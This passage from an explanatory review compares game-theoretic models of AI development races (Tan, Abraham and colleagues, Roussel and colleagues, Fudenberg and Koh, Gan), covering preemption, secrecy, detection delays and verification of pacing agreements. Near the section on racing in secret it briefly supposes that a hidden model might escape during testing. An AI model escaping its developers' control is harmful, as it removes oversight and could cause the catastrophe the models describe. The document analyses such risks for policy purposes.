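If its rival waits, a developer does best to wait too, but only while it would lose by deploying alone. Above a value of 66.7, it gains by deploying even if its rival would have waited forever.

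Suppose the value of AGI is rising steadily, and one developer plans to deploy when it reaches 90. The other expects to lose 50 as the follower, so it would rather deploy at 89, where it expects to gain 20. The first developer then prefers to deploy at 88. The undercutting continues even below 66.7, where the leader expects a loss, because losing 24 at a value of 40, for example, is still better than losing 50 as the follower. It stops at 11.1, where the leader and the follower expect equal losses. If deploying is certain to become worthwhile at some date, whatever the rival does, fear of a shared catastrophe cannot hold the developers back until then.

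The undercutting can begin even if the date is uncertain. If the value moves gradually but at random, it may never reach the level at which a lone developer would deploy. But whenever it came close, each developer would expect the other to deploy soon, and the undercutting would begin. In the standard preemption game, too, the racers invest when demand reaches 5.33, although it may never reach the monopolist's threshold of 8.

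A sudden jump in value is different. Suppose AGI is worth 40 today, but an unpredictable breakthrough could raise its value to 200. Both developers would then try to deploy, and each would gain 35 on average. Neither can plan to deploy just before the breakthrough because neither can predict it, and a developer that deployed now would lose 24, so both can wait.

Safety research can also cause restraint to break down, even if the value of AGI never changes. Suppose AGI is always worth 40, and its chance of safety rises with time as in Tan's model, reaching 90% after ten years. After about twelve and a half years, the chance of safety reaches 94% and deploying alone becomes worthwhile. But if each developer can move moments before the other, each has a reason to deploy slightly earlier than its rival, which brings deployment forward until leading is no better than following. That point comes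 after only 15 months, when the chance of safety is 25% and each developer expects to lose 375.

Restraint can last if neither developer will ever gain by deploying alone. This would be the case if both knew that AGI would never be worth more than 60 and never be more than 90% safe. A worse catastrophe makes lasting restraint more likely. With a loss of 5,000 each, AGI would have to be worth 566.7 before a lone developer broke even. Danger therefore affects whether restraint is possible, but not where the race ends once restraint has failed.

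Tan allows for temporary restraint. A leader that was sure its rival could not deploy for a long time would again wait until deployment was worthwhile in itself. But a developer that saw its rival nearing deployment might rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything.

### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, also arrived at the coordination game, but in a different way. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so receives A, and the other receives B from adopting the technology later.

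At equal speeds, each country has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%. The gain from accelerating alone is then 16, before subtracting c. Each country's expected payoffs are as follows.

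| Shared cost of acceleration | Both keep to baseline | Accelerate alone | Keep to baseline alone | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 66 | 34 | 50 |
| 30 | 60 | 46 | 14 | 30 |

When the cost c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, regardless of what the other does, even though each gets 50 if both accelerate and would get 60 if both kept to baseline. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Once c exceeds 16, it becomes a coordination game. When c is 30, for example, a country that expects the other to keep to baseline should do the same.

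If the other country accelerates, accelerating is better by 16 in both rows because the shared loss applies either way. Tan describes the same cancellation, but it occurs only when the rival accelerates.

Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe countries deciding whether to start a race, whereas in a race already under way each side assumes the other will accelerate. But an agreement could change that expectation. A treaty needs penalties that outweigh the temptation to cheat in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a coordination game it only needs to convince each side that the other will comply. Tan's objection that a voluntary pause leaves the payoffs unchanged is therefore much weaker in a coordination game, at least while no approaching date would cause restraint to unravel.

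Abraham and colleagues also consider a game that continues until AGI arrives, with countries earning money from ordinary AI until then. This can make restraint harder. Suppose there is a 10% chance of AGI in each round, and a country that accelerates alone earns 2 more per round than at baseline. If the countries choose one pace and keep to it, restraint is stable only if c exceeds 34, rather than 16.

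The threat of retaliation can reverse this. Suppose each country earns 5 a round if both keep to baseline, 7 if it accelerates alone, and 3 if both accelerate. If each would respond to a single violation by accelerating permanently, restraint is stable even when c is zero, because a country that cheats gains 2 in one round and loses 2 in every later round. The threat works only if countries can detect cheating.

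In this model, somebody is certain to build AGI, so restraint means developing it carefully. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026, considers a stronger form of restraint, which is not building superintelligence at all. It finds that this restraint is stable once the chance of doom exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the gain from winning and D is the loss from doom. The cutoff is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

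This cutoff doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. Apart from the cost of deployment, the condition matches Tan's break-even threshold, expressed as a probability instead of a value. But the result depends on how a decision-maker compares winning with doom. One reader objected that someone who otherwise expects to die of old age might see superintelligence as a chance to live almost forever, and that for such a person nine to one could be far too high.

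### Self-interest and a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which would be a catastrophe for both states. A safe win is worth 1, and C is the harm from a catastrophe, measured on the same scale.

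Their formulas give the following thresholds for two equally capable states. Between the thresholds, both racing and pausing are stable.

| Assumptions | Only racing is stable if C is below | Only pausing is stable if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low technological uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser of a safe race gets 0.3, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

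Uncertainty helps because it makes a burst of speed less likely to decide the race. The second threshold is more surprising, because above it a state would pause even if its rival raced. No catastrophe is large enough to have this effect in the models of Tan or Abraham and colleagues.

The second threshold arises here because a pausing state can still win. With low uncertainty, it has an 18% chance of developing superintelligence before a racing rival, and its system would be perfectly safe, so pausing reduces the total risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. But a state that had really stopped could not win, so what Roussel and colleagues call a pause is closer to careful development. If the pausing state had no chance of winning, its pause would not reduce the risk, and the second threshold would disappear.

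Suppose the states are unequal, and the stronger one would have an 88% chance of winning if both made the same choice. In a winner-take-all race with low uncertainty, the stronger state would pause if C were between 1.4 and 3.6, while the weaker state would race. The stronger state can pause because it would probably win anyway, but the weaker state would have little chance unless it raced.

Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited but growing. They cite public letters, opinion polls and the government safety institutes founded since 2023 as signs that people increasingly fear losing control of AI. These show rising concern, but not whether any government thinks a catastrophe would be bad enough to exceed its own threshold. The states in the model also choose only once. Roussel and colleagues expect that with repeated choices, pausing would be rational only until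 further safety gains were worth less than getting ahead of the rival. If both states could foresee that moment, they might abandon restraint long before it came.

### Stopping when the rival can see it

Dangers may accumulate as AI advances, instead of all arising from one decision. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds cumulative risks to a model of the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. Fudenberg and Koh work out in detail how this can happen between two firms that watch each other.

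In *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), Fudenberg and Koh assume that two firms advance their technology at the same speed until they choose to stop, and that stopping is permanent. The hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens given that none has happened yet, depends on how far the leading firm has advanced. A catastrophe ends both firms' profits forever. If both firms stop before a catastrophe, the danger ends and they keep earning money from what they have already built.

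A firm deciding whether to continue compares the rate at which further development would raise all its future profits with the hazard rate, the rate at which it risks losing them all in a catastrophe. If profits would grow at 30% a year and the hazard rate is 20% a year, continuing is worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh show that neither firm develops past the level at which this comparison would favor stopping even if its rival had just stopped there.

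The proof works backward from what happens if one firm stops there. The other firm sees this at once. Because its rival will never advance again, developing further would give it the largest possible advantage, but even that is not worth the danger, so it stops too. Knowing this, the first firm can stop without being overtaken. In Tan's race, by contrast, a developer that holds back leaves its rival free to win.

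Development also always continues at least to the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a more advanced rival never reduces the percentage gain from a firm's own progress, so the last firm still developing has at least as much reason to continue as one whose rival never advanced.

In one of their examples, each firm earns a share of a prize. The prize grows at a rate of 0.3 with the firm's own technology, and the share depends on which firm is ahead. A contest weight, γ, measures how strongly the share responds to a lead. When the firms are level, a small advance raises profits at a rate of 0.3 + γ/2. If the hazard rate starts at h and grows at a rate of 0.4, the ceiling on development is

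(1/0.4) × ln((0.3 + γ/2)/h)

The last column of the table adds up the hazard along the way.

| Contest weight | Initial hazard rate | Minimum development | Ceiling | Chance of catastrophe before the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 63% |

Danger restrains these firms, and doubling the hazard lowers the ceiling from 3.5 to 1.7. But the restraint comes very late, because two firms that advance to 3.5 have a 78% chance of causing a catastrophe before they get there. If they could make a binding agreement to stop together, they would stop at 1.0, since neither gains market share when both advance equally.

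The two firms cannot reach 1.0 by themselves, because if both planned to stop there, each would do better to continue a little longer and take the larger share. In the example with a contest weight of 1 and the lower hazard, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which both firms stop at 3.5, even though both know in advance which of them will stop first. When the contest weight exceeds about 1.8, the first firm to stop does so earlier, and the other continues for a while but still stops below the ceiling.

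These limits require each firm to see immediately when the other stops, and to trust that the other is rational. They also require stopping to be irreversible. A real developer that paused could resume, so its rival might not treat the pause as a reason to stop.

### Keeping pace with safety work

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh drop the assumption of irreversible stopping. Each firm can choose any speed from zero to full and change it at any time. Safety work advances at a fixed speed, slower than full-speed development. The progress of safety work sets a safety threshold, the highest capability that carries no risk. The danger begins when the more capable firm passes this threshold and continues, even during a pause, until safety work catches up.

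Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, which means developing at full speed, with pacing, which means developing only as fast as safety work advances. If two firms start level at the threshold and both pace, they never run any risk. A firm that is behind may race to catch up while the leader paces.

Three rates determine which pattern is stable. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. Safety work advances at speed g, where full-speed development has speed 1. The effective hazard summarizes the danger. It is the constant hazard rate that would reduce the payoff from racing as much as the true, changing rate does.

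| Effective hazard | With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 | What is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Only pacing |

Below 0.5, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, even after allowing for the danger, so they have no cooperation problem as far as profits are concerned. Pacing could not last anyway, because a firm that always races sets the frontier by itself. Whatever its rival does, it faces the same danger as if both were racing and earns at least as much as it would in that case.

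When the effective hazard is between 0.5 and 1, both firms would prefer that they both pace, but a firm whose rival is determined to race does better by racing too. Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9 and the discount rate is 3, as in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples. Pacing together is worth 0.4 for each unit of current profit, and racing together is worth 0.345. If a firm with a small lead paced until a racing rival caught up and then raced, it would earn 0.340. This is slightly less than it would earn by racing from the start, so it would not slow down alone.

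When this value is above 1, a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never will. The danger depends only on the more capable firm, so a leader that stays at the safety threshold removes all risk until its rival catches up. That safe period is worth more to the leader than the part of its lead it gives up, so both firms racing forever is no longer a stable outcome.

In the middle range, the threat of a race can also enforce pacing. Both firms pace until either one races, and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that this works whenever pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together. The threat is credible because a firm's best response to a racing rival is to race too.

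If firms discount the future at 10% a year, a discount rate of 3 per unit of time means that one unit lasts 30 years. An effective hazard of 0.9 is then about 3% a year, and the two cutoffs are about 1.7% and 3.3%. With a constant hazard, the firms would pause if safety work could catch up within about 3.7 years. If safety work were further behind, they would race, even though pacing would have been stable had they started it early enough.

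Faster safety work lowers both cutoffs, because racing then adds less growth. If safety advanced at 0.75 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and a constant hazard of 0.9 would rule out permanent racing. If the hazard instead rises in proportion to how far capabilities are ahead of safety, racing can remain stable even when safety work is almost as fast as full-speed development. When the hazard rises during a race, patient firms have more reason to choose pacing, because the greatest dangers come later and these firms give them more weight.

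The cutoffs could be very high for companies growing as fast as today's AI developers. If their profits grew 20 percentage points a year faster when both firms raced than when both paced, pacing would require an effective hazard of at least 20% a year. The cutoff is this high partly because the firms in the model count a catastrophe only as the loss of their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. Executives who feared for their own lives might also slow down at a lower risk.

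### Why the results differ from Tan's

Whether danger restrains a race depends first on what a player expects to happen if it holds back. In Tan's equations, the rival deploys anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's two models, the rival may hold back in response, which removes some of the danger. These two models don't require a catastrophe to harm the firm that caused it more than its rival.

The prize also differs. In Tan's model, the follower gets nothing, or at most a fixed share that it does not have to earn. In *Racing to Ruin* and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, both firms earn money continuously, even if one falls behind. Each therefore has profits to protect from a catastrophe, and neither can lose everything to its rival at a single moment.

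Fudenberg and Koh also rule out the kind of date from which restraint unravels. In *Racing to Ruin*, once stopping is best, it remains best, because the hazard never falls and the percentage gain from further development does not recover enough to make continuing worthwhile. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety improves, but the firms use each improvement as it comes, so they never build up an unused opportunity that one of them could suddenly seize. In Tan's model, by contrast, waiting makes AGI steadily safer and therefore more tempting to deploy.

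The remaining difference is that deployment happens all at once in Tan's model, so a firm can win by moving just before its rival, which has no time to respond. Suppose two pacing firms knew that the first to reach a certain level of capability would win a decisive prize. If one sped up shortly before they got there, the other would see this immediately and speed up too. They would still arrive together, having taken a risk without either gaining a lead. So even a winner-take-all prize need not start a race if developers can reach it only gradually and in full view of each other.

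## Whether rivals can see each other's progress

AI developers see only part of each other's progress. A company can try its rival's newest model on the day of release, but it can only guess what the rival is testing internally. The standard preemption game instead assumes that each investor knows when the other would invest and sees immediately when it has.

### Secrecy in preemption games

One might expect a firm to rush more if it can't see how close its rival is. Economists have mostly found the opposite. Lambrecht and Perraudin (1999), in *Real Options and Preemption Under Incomplete Information*, study a winner-take-all market in which each firm knows its own costs but not its rival's. Whenever demand climbs to a new peak, the rival may turn out to have low costs and invest first. Let h measure this risk, so that h = 1 means a 1% chance of losing the market for every 1% that demand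 rises above its previous peak. With the interest rate, volatility and cost from the earlier example, their formula puts the firm's threshold at

x = 4(2 + h)/(1 + h)

A firm that faces no risk of preemption has h = 0 and waits until 8, as a monopolist would. With one rival and h = 1 it invests at 6, and with five such rivals it invests at about 4.7. If two firms know that their costs are identical, h rises without limit and they invest at 4, where the option to wait is worthless. Not knowing a rival's costs therefore preserves some of the value of waiting. If the rival doesn't invest at a new peak, that is also good news for the firm, because it rules out the lowest costs the rival might have had.

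*Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models two firms whose inventions improve at random moments. Either firm can end the race by patenting what it has. If the firms can see each other's progress, each wants to patent just before the other does, and they end up patenting small inventions early. If progress is secret, neither can time its patent this way, and both wait longer on average. But a firm that has heard nothing for years increasingly suspects that its rival has something ready, so it settles for a smaller invention than it would have accepted at the start.

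*Potential competition in preemption games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2012) models a firm that doesn't know whether a rival even exists until the rival moves. In this model too, secrecy tends to preserve some of the profit that firms would lose in a race.

Secret failures slow firms down for a different reason. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information disclosure in preemption races*, study firms that each run their own tests on the same risky project. The tests can show that the project is bad but can never prove that it is good. If failures are secret, a firm that gets to invest first has to consider that its rivals may have found the project to be bad and given up. This winner's curse, in which winning the race is itself a bad sign, makes each firm want more evidence before it invests.

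Suppose a project has an even chance of being good, costs 0.7, and pays the first investor 1 if it is good. Each of two firms runs tests that expose a bad project at a rate of 80% a year. If every failure becomes public, both firms try to invest after 6.4 months. If failures stay secret, neither invests for at least 12.7 months. But the chance that somebody invests in a bad project is 21% in both cases. Firms learn faster when failures are public, but because they are racing, they also invest sooner. If they shared their failures and still waited 12.7 months, that chance would fall to 9%.

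Secrecy may still be preferable if a failed project would harm other people, but only because it postpones the harm. Bobtcheff and colleagues also find that a firm gains an advantage by disclosing less than its rival, since it learns from the rival's failures while revealing little about its own. They conclude that governments should first make competition less winner-take-all and only then promote disclosure.

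### What outsiders can see of AI development

Data centers and chip sales are the easiest things to observe. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which makes TPU chips with Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Those chips had twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments.

Rivals can see each other's releases, but not the reasons for a jump in capability. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considers explanations for the strong results of Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic might simply have caught up after lagging behind, or used an unusually large amount of computing power. AI might have begun to learn general skills for working as an agent, or to make Anthropic's researchers much more productive, though Todd doubts the productivity explanation. A rival would want to know which explanation was true, because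 a large training run is easier to match than research that speeds itself up.

Outsiders also misjudge how much computing power goes into a model. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates for the company's models have typically been too high. He reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Willison (2025) reproduces a note from a writer whom Anthropic had told that an earlier model, Sonnet 3.7, also fell below that level. A company that overestimates the computing power behind a rival's model will underestimate the rival's methods. It may also wrongly assume that developers with less hardware are far behind.

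Even an accurate compute total would be a poor guide to capability. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, training a model to reason can add far more capability per operation than the initial training on text. In a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN worries that Kaplan's figures are bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller clusters may soon be dangerous too. One reader replied that the figures cover most of Anthropic's models but perhaps not its largest.

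Companies have begun to publish a little more about their progress. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan published Anthropic's record in return, noting that labs rarely share such data. Pachocki proposes common limits, based partly on loss, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. But loss does not reflect improvements from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve problems, so a developer's models could become more capable while its loss stayed constant.

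The models that companies use internally are even harder to see. Fudenberg and Koh cite METR's May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* as evidence of a gap between internal and public capabilities. METR is an organization that evaluates AI models, and its report assessed the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, only evidence from inside the companies, not public benchmarks, can reveal how much AI is speeding up AI research.

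Some of that evidence now reaches evaluators but not rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions about risk. Even with access, both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the material.

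The law requires developers to disclose little that would help a competitor. President Trump rescinded President Biden's order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information (Arbel and Tokson 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). California's law on the most powerful models requires the largest developers to give state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Officials may learn something about a hidden model from these summaries, but rivals do not.

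Anthropic has volunteered to go further. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The outside evaluators Amodei promised to admit are to monitor figures like these.

### How quickly a stop becomes visible

Secrecy does more damage when developers are trying to hold back together. In the main model of *Racing to Ruin*, two firms can stop because each would immediately see the other stop. Fudenberg and Koh also study a version in which a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Until then, it keeps developing, which takes business from the firm that stopped and exposes both to the danger.

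In the main example, if one unit of time is a year, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year and its rival's progress lowers them at 25%. The hazard rate of catastrophe is 100% a year, and firms discount the future at 10%. For each unit of current yearly profit, a future in which both firms have stopped is worth 10, racing until the catastrophe is worth 1.2, and stopping without the rival ever noticing is worth 0.7. A firm that stops first is therefore worse off than if it had kept racing, unless its rival notices in time.

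The gamble is worthwhile if the rate of detection exceeds

rα/(λ − α + β)

where r is the discount rate, λ is the hazard rate, and α and β are the effects of a firm's own progress and its rival's. In the example this is 1/15, which means an average delay of 15 years. If detection takes longer, racing forever is an equilibrium, although firms that could see each other immediately would never do it.

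No developer is likely to hide a halt for 15 years. The 15-year limit is long because the example assumes that a catastrophe would happen within about a year, so even a small chance of a safe future is worth a lot. With a hazard rate of 55% and a discount rate of 30%, the limit falls to two years.

Outcomes in which both firms stop also remain stable when detection is slow, so a race is not inevitable. Even with fast detection, both firms may continue past the ceiling, because each would like the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh show that when detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the detection delay.

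### Trust and the temptation to check

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival would stop if stopping made sense. Fudenberg and Koh next let each firm suspect that its rival will continue whatever happens. They call such a rival "crazy", but a developer convinced that AI was safe would behave the same way.

Firms that are willing to stop can do so together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope the other follows. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to the same example. The percentages are each firm's estimate of the chance that its rival is willing to stop.

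| Average delay before a firm sees that its rival has stopped | Low trust: both always race | Medium trust: stopping and racing are both stable | High trust: two willing firms are likely to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Below 6.9% | 6.9% to 30% | Above 30% |
| 2 years | Below 8.7% | 8.7% to 17% | Above 17% |
| 1 year | Below 11% | None | Above 11% |
| 3 months | Below 6.3% | None | Above 6.3% |

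With medium trust, firms can stop on an agreed date, but neither would stop first if it expected the other to race. With high trust, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and the chance that two firms willing to stop will race forever falls quickly as trust rises. That chance is at most 1.5% if the delay is one year and each firm thinks the other is equally likely to be willing or unwilling.

Faster detection can make restraint harder before making it easier. Suppose each firm gives its rival an 8% chance of being willing to stop. If detection takes four years, they could stop together. If it takes one or two years, they would always race. If it takes three months, stopping together would be possible again.

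However, a firm can break the agreement slightly by continuing until it sees that the other has stopped. When detection takes four years, the firm runs a great risk for a long time by doing this, so it might as well stop on the agreed date. When detection takes two years, the firm gives up less and risks less by checking first than by trusting the rival, but if both firms check first, neither stops. When detection takes three months, one firm can stop without an agreement and lose little, because a willing rival would soon notice and follow.

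The levels of trust required in the table are low because the danger is so high. If the hazard rate were 60% a year instead of 100%, a one-year delay would require trust of about 25% rather than 11%. Transparency cannot replace trust entirely. Even with immediate detection, the firms in the original example would always race if they gave each other less than a 4.7% chance of being willing to stop.

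### Racing in secret

A developer that has promised to go slowly could also secretly speed up. Fudenberg and Koh examine this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* by adding a deployment lag, the time between when a developer has a capability internally and when rivals can see it.

Suppose a firm's profits rise at a rate of 80% a year when it develops at full speed and fall at 40% a year when its rival does. Safety work advances at half of full speed, and firms discount the future at 50% a year. The two cutoffs for the effective hazard are then 20% and 40% a year. If the hazard rate is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the following limits.

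| Hazard rate per year | Longest deployment lag at which both firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 20% | Pacing fails at every lag |
| 22% | 4 months |
| 25% | 11 months |
| 30% | 2 years |
| 40% or more | Pacing can last at any lag |

Between the cutoffs, pacing again depends on the threat of a permanent race. If the lag is a year, a developer that cheats can work at twice the agreed speed for a year before its rival responds. This gives it a permanent lead equal to half a year of full-speed work. A longer lag allows a larger lead, which makes cheating more attractive. Above 40%, the danger alone deters cheating. At every lag, it is also an equilibrium for both developers to race, so quick disclosure makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

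The table probably understates the problem. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a hidden model brings its developer no profit and poses no danger until deployment. In practice, a hidden model might speed up its developer's research, which would make a secret lead more valuable. It might also escape during testing, so a secret race could end in catastrophe before rivals knew about it.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the lag. An evaluator might tell rivals that a developer was keeping its promise without revealing how its models worked, which would suit companies that want to slow down but keep their methods secret.

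Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose checking how companies use their chips. Each company would log every job and disclose what share of its computing power went into making its models more capable. In their illustration, that share is 66% without pacing and 20% with it. They consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but estimate that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. Audits that accurate could distinguish a company that had slowed down this much from one that had not, but could miss small violations.

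### Warnings that rivals doubt

Evidence of danger may be as hard to share as evidence of restraint. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, describes two labs with private systems for detecting danger. Each lab chooses whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Each knows that the other may exaggerate a warning to slow it down.

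Suppose a rival initially thinks there is a 10% chance of serious danger. Suppose also that a lab always reports danger when it finds it, but raises a false alarm half the time when it finds none. A warning then raises the rival's estimate to only 18%. For a warning to raise it to 50%, a lab that found no danger could raise a false alarm at most one time in nine. Bobtcheff and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a firm cannot invent a failed test. They point out that if it could, every firm would claim to have found one and nobody would learn anything.

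In the early-warning model, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to check it independently. A developer that is far ahead may be the first to see a new danger, but its rivals have no comparable system to check the claim on. Even a convincing warning may fail, because labs that fear losing their place in the race demand too much evidence before they act. A public disaster would be much harder to fake than a warning, but Tan expects that it would not slow a race by itself.

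### Fear of an unseen rival and doubt about its restraint

In most of the preemption games, hidden progress delays investment, because a firm cannot invest just before a rival does if it does not know the rival's plans. Secrecy could also delay investment by AI developers that are racing anyway. But it can also keep a developer from learning that its rivals are far enough behind for it to wait.

When developers would prefer to hold back together, secrecy makes a race more likely. In the earlier coordination game with AGI worth 40, a developer should wait only if it thinks its rival is at least 35% likely to wait too. That confidence is hard to reach when the rival's internal models are secret. Outsiders can see new data centers and chip orders, which show that a rival is able to race, but most of the evidence that it has chosen not to is inside the company.

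For developers that want to slow down, doubt about a rival's restraint is therefore probably the more serious problem. Publishing everything might solve it, since *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that developers would slow to the coordinated pace if they all shared their capability findings at once. Partial disclosure is riskier, because if a company revealed that it was close to a breakthrough, its rivals might hurry to get there first. They would have less reason to hurry if an evaluator confirmed that the company was keeping to an agreed pace.

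## How much of the speed comes from the contest and how much from shared risk

Developers may fail to hold back together because they are competing for the prize, or because they ignore the danger that their speed creates for everyone else. Qi separated these two causes for the release of a single system. Gan separates them for the speed of AI research and quantifies each in a model.

### Research, safety and the odds of winning

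Gan's model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of AI research and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical developers each choose a fixed share of their computing power to spend on capability research. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. At what Gan calls full speed, capability research gets 50% and the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

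Computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do, so a developer that slows down has more computing power when it reaches each later stage. Halving the research share to 25% therefore lengthens the takeoff period only to 22.1 months.

Safety knowledge builds up over time, and a year of safety research cuts the hazard rate at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been. More capable models are more dangerous. When developers move at full speed, half of the danger comes from having such models and half from training stronger ones whose properties nobody yet knows. Three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the capability scale, which developers cross in about three months at full speed.

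Delay gives safety research more time, but it also means spending more months with dangerous models. If all three developers were moving at full speed and each delayed by a month, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%. Once they have slowed down a lot, a further month helps less, because safety research has already removed most of the danger.

A developer that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize, but not certain to. A one-year lead multiplies its odds against each rival by 2.5, so a developer that arrives one year before two rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three arrive together. Each developer also has a business that it keeps even if a rival wins the prize. The prize is worth as much as the three businesses combined, and a catastrophe caused by any developer destroys everything.

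### The price of one more month

Gan defines a developer's hurdle as the smallest safety gain for which it would accept one more month of delay. The gain is easiest to measure as a percentage increase in the chance of avoiding catastrophe, because a 1% relative increase in that chance raises the expected value of everything the developer owns by 1%.

Suppose first that a common rule sets the same research share for everyone. A month's delay lowers the value of each developer's position by 0.25%, since Gan sets the discount rate at 3% a year. No developer falls behind the others, because all three arrive a month later. The delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by at least 0.25%.

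A developer that delays alone removes only its own third of the danger. Even without a contest, it will accept the delay only if the same delay by all three would raise the chance of survival by at least 0.75%, since its third of that gain then matches the 0.25% it gives up. Its delay would also benefit its rivals, but it ignores this benefit, known as the hazard externality, when deciding.

The contest adds a larger cost. Suppose each business is worth 1 and the prize is worth 3. With a one in three chance of winning, a developer's position is worth 2. Arriving a month later than its rivals lowers that chance by about 1.7 percentage points, which costs it 0.05, or 2.5% of its position. Together with discounting, the delay now costs 2.75%. Because the developer removes only a third of the danger, a month's delay by all three would have to be worth three times as much, or about 8.3%. The general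 formula is

hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of developers, r the monthly discount rate, κ the strength of the contest (0.075 here) and π the prize's share of the total value at stake (one half).

Danger restrains these developers, unlike the racers in Tan's model, because a developer that slows down makes a catastrophe less likely even if the others don't. But each developer takes into account only a small part of that benefit and has a lot to lose in the contest, so it slows down far less than it should.

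### Why the split depends on the order

The following table shows what happens when Gan removes the contest, the hazard externality, or both. Gan removes the externality by making each developer count all the harm its own research adds, which is what charging the developer for its rivals' expected losses would do.

| What remains besides discounting | Hurdle for a month's delay | Share of computing power for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
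|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality (racing) | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. If Gan removes the contest first, the chance falls by 63 points, or 91% of the total reduction. If Gan removes the externality first, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterward accounts for 39% of the total reduction. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction.

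Neither order of removing the two causes is more correct, because their effects multiply. The contest makes the hurdle 11 times as high, with or without the externality, and the externality makes it three times as high, with or without the contest. Removing either one therefore reduces the danger a lot, but whichever Gan removes second has less danger left to reduce. The contest explains over 90% of the gap only if it is removed first.

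The common rule in the last row nearly halts research at first. But computing power grows almost 2,900-fold in 69 months, so by the end the 0.06% devoted to research is more than three times what the racing developers devote to it at the start. A government worried about foreign rivals might not wait that long. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, the best research share would be 7.7%, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

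### Assumed speed and assumed danger

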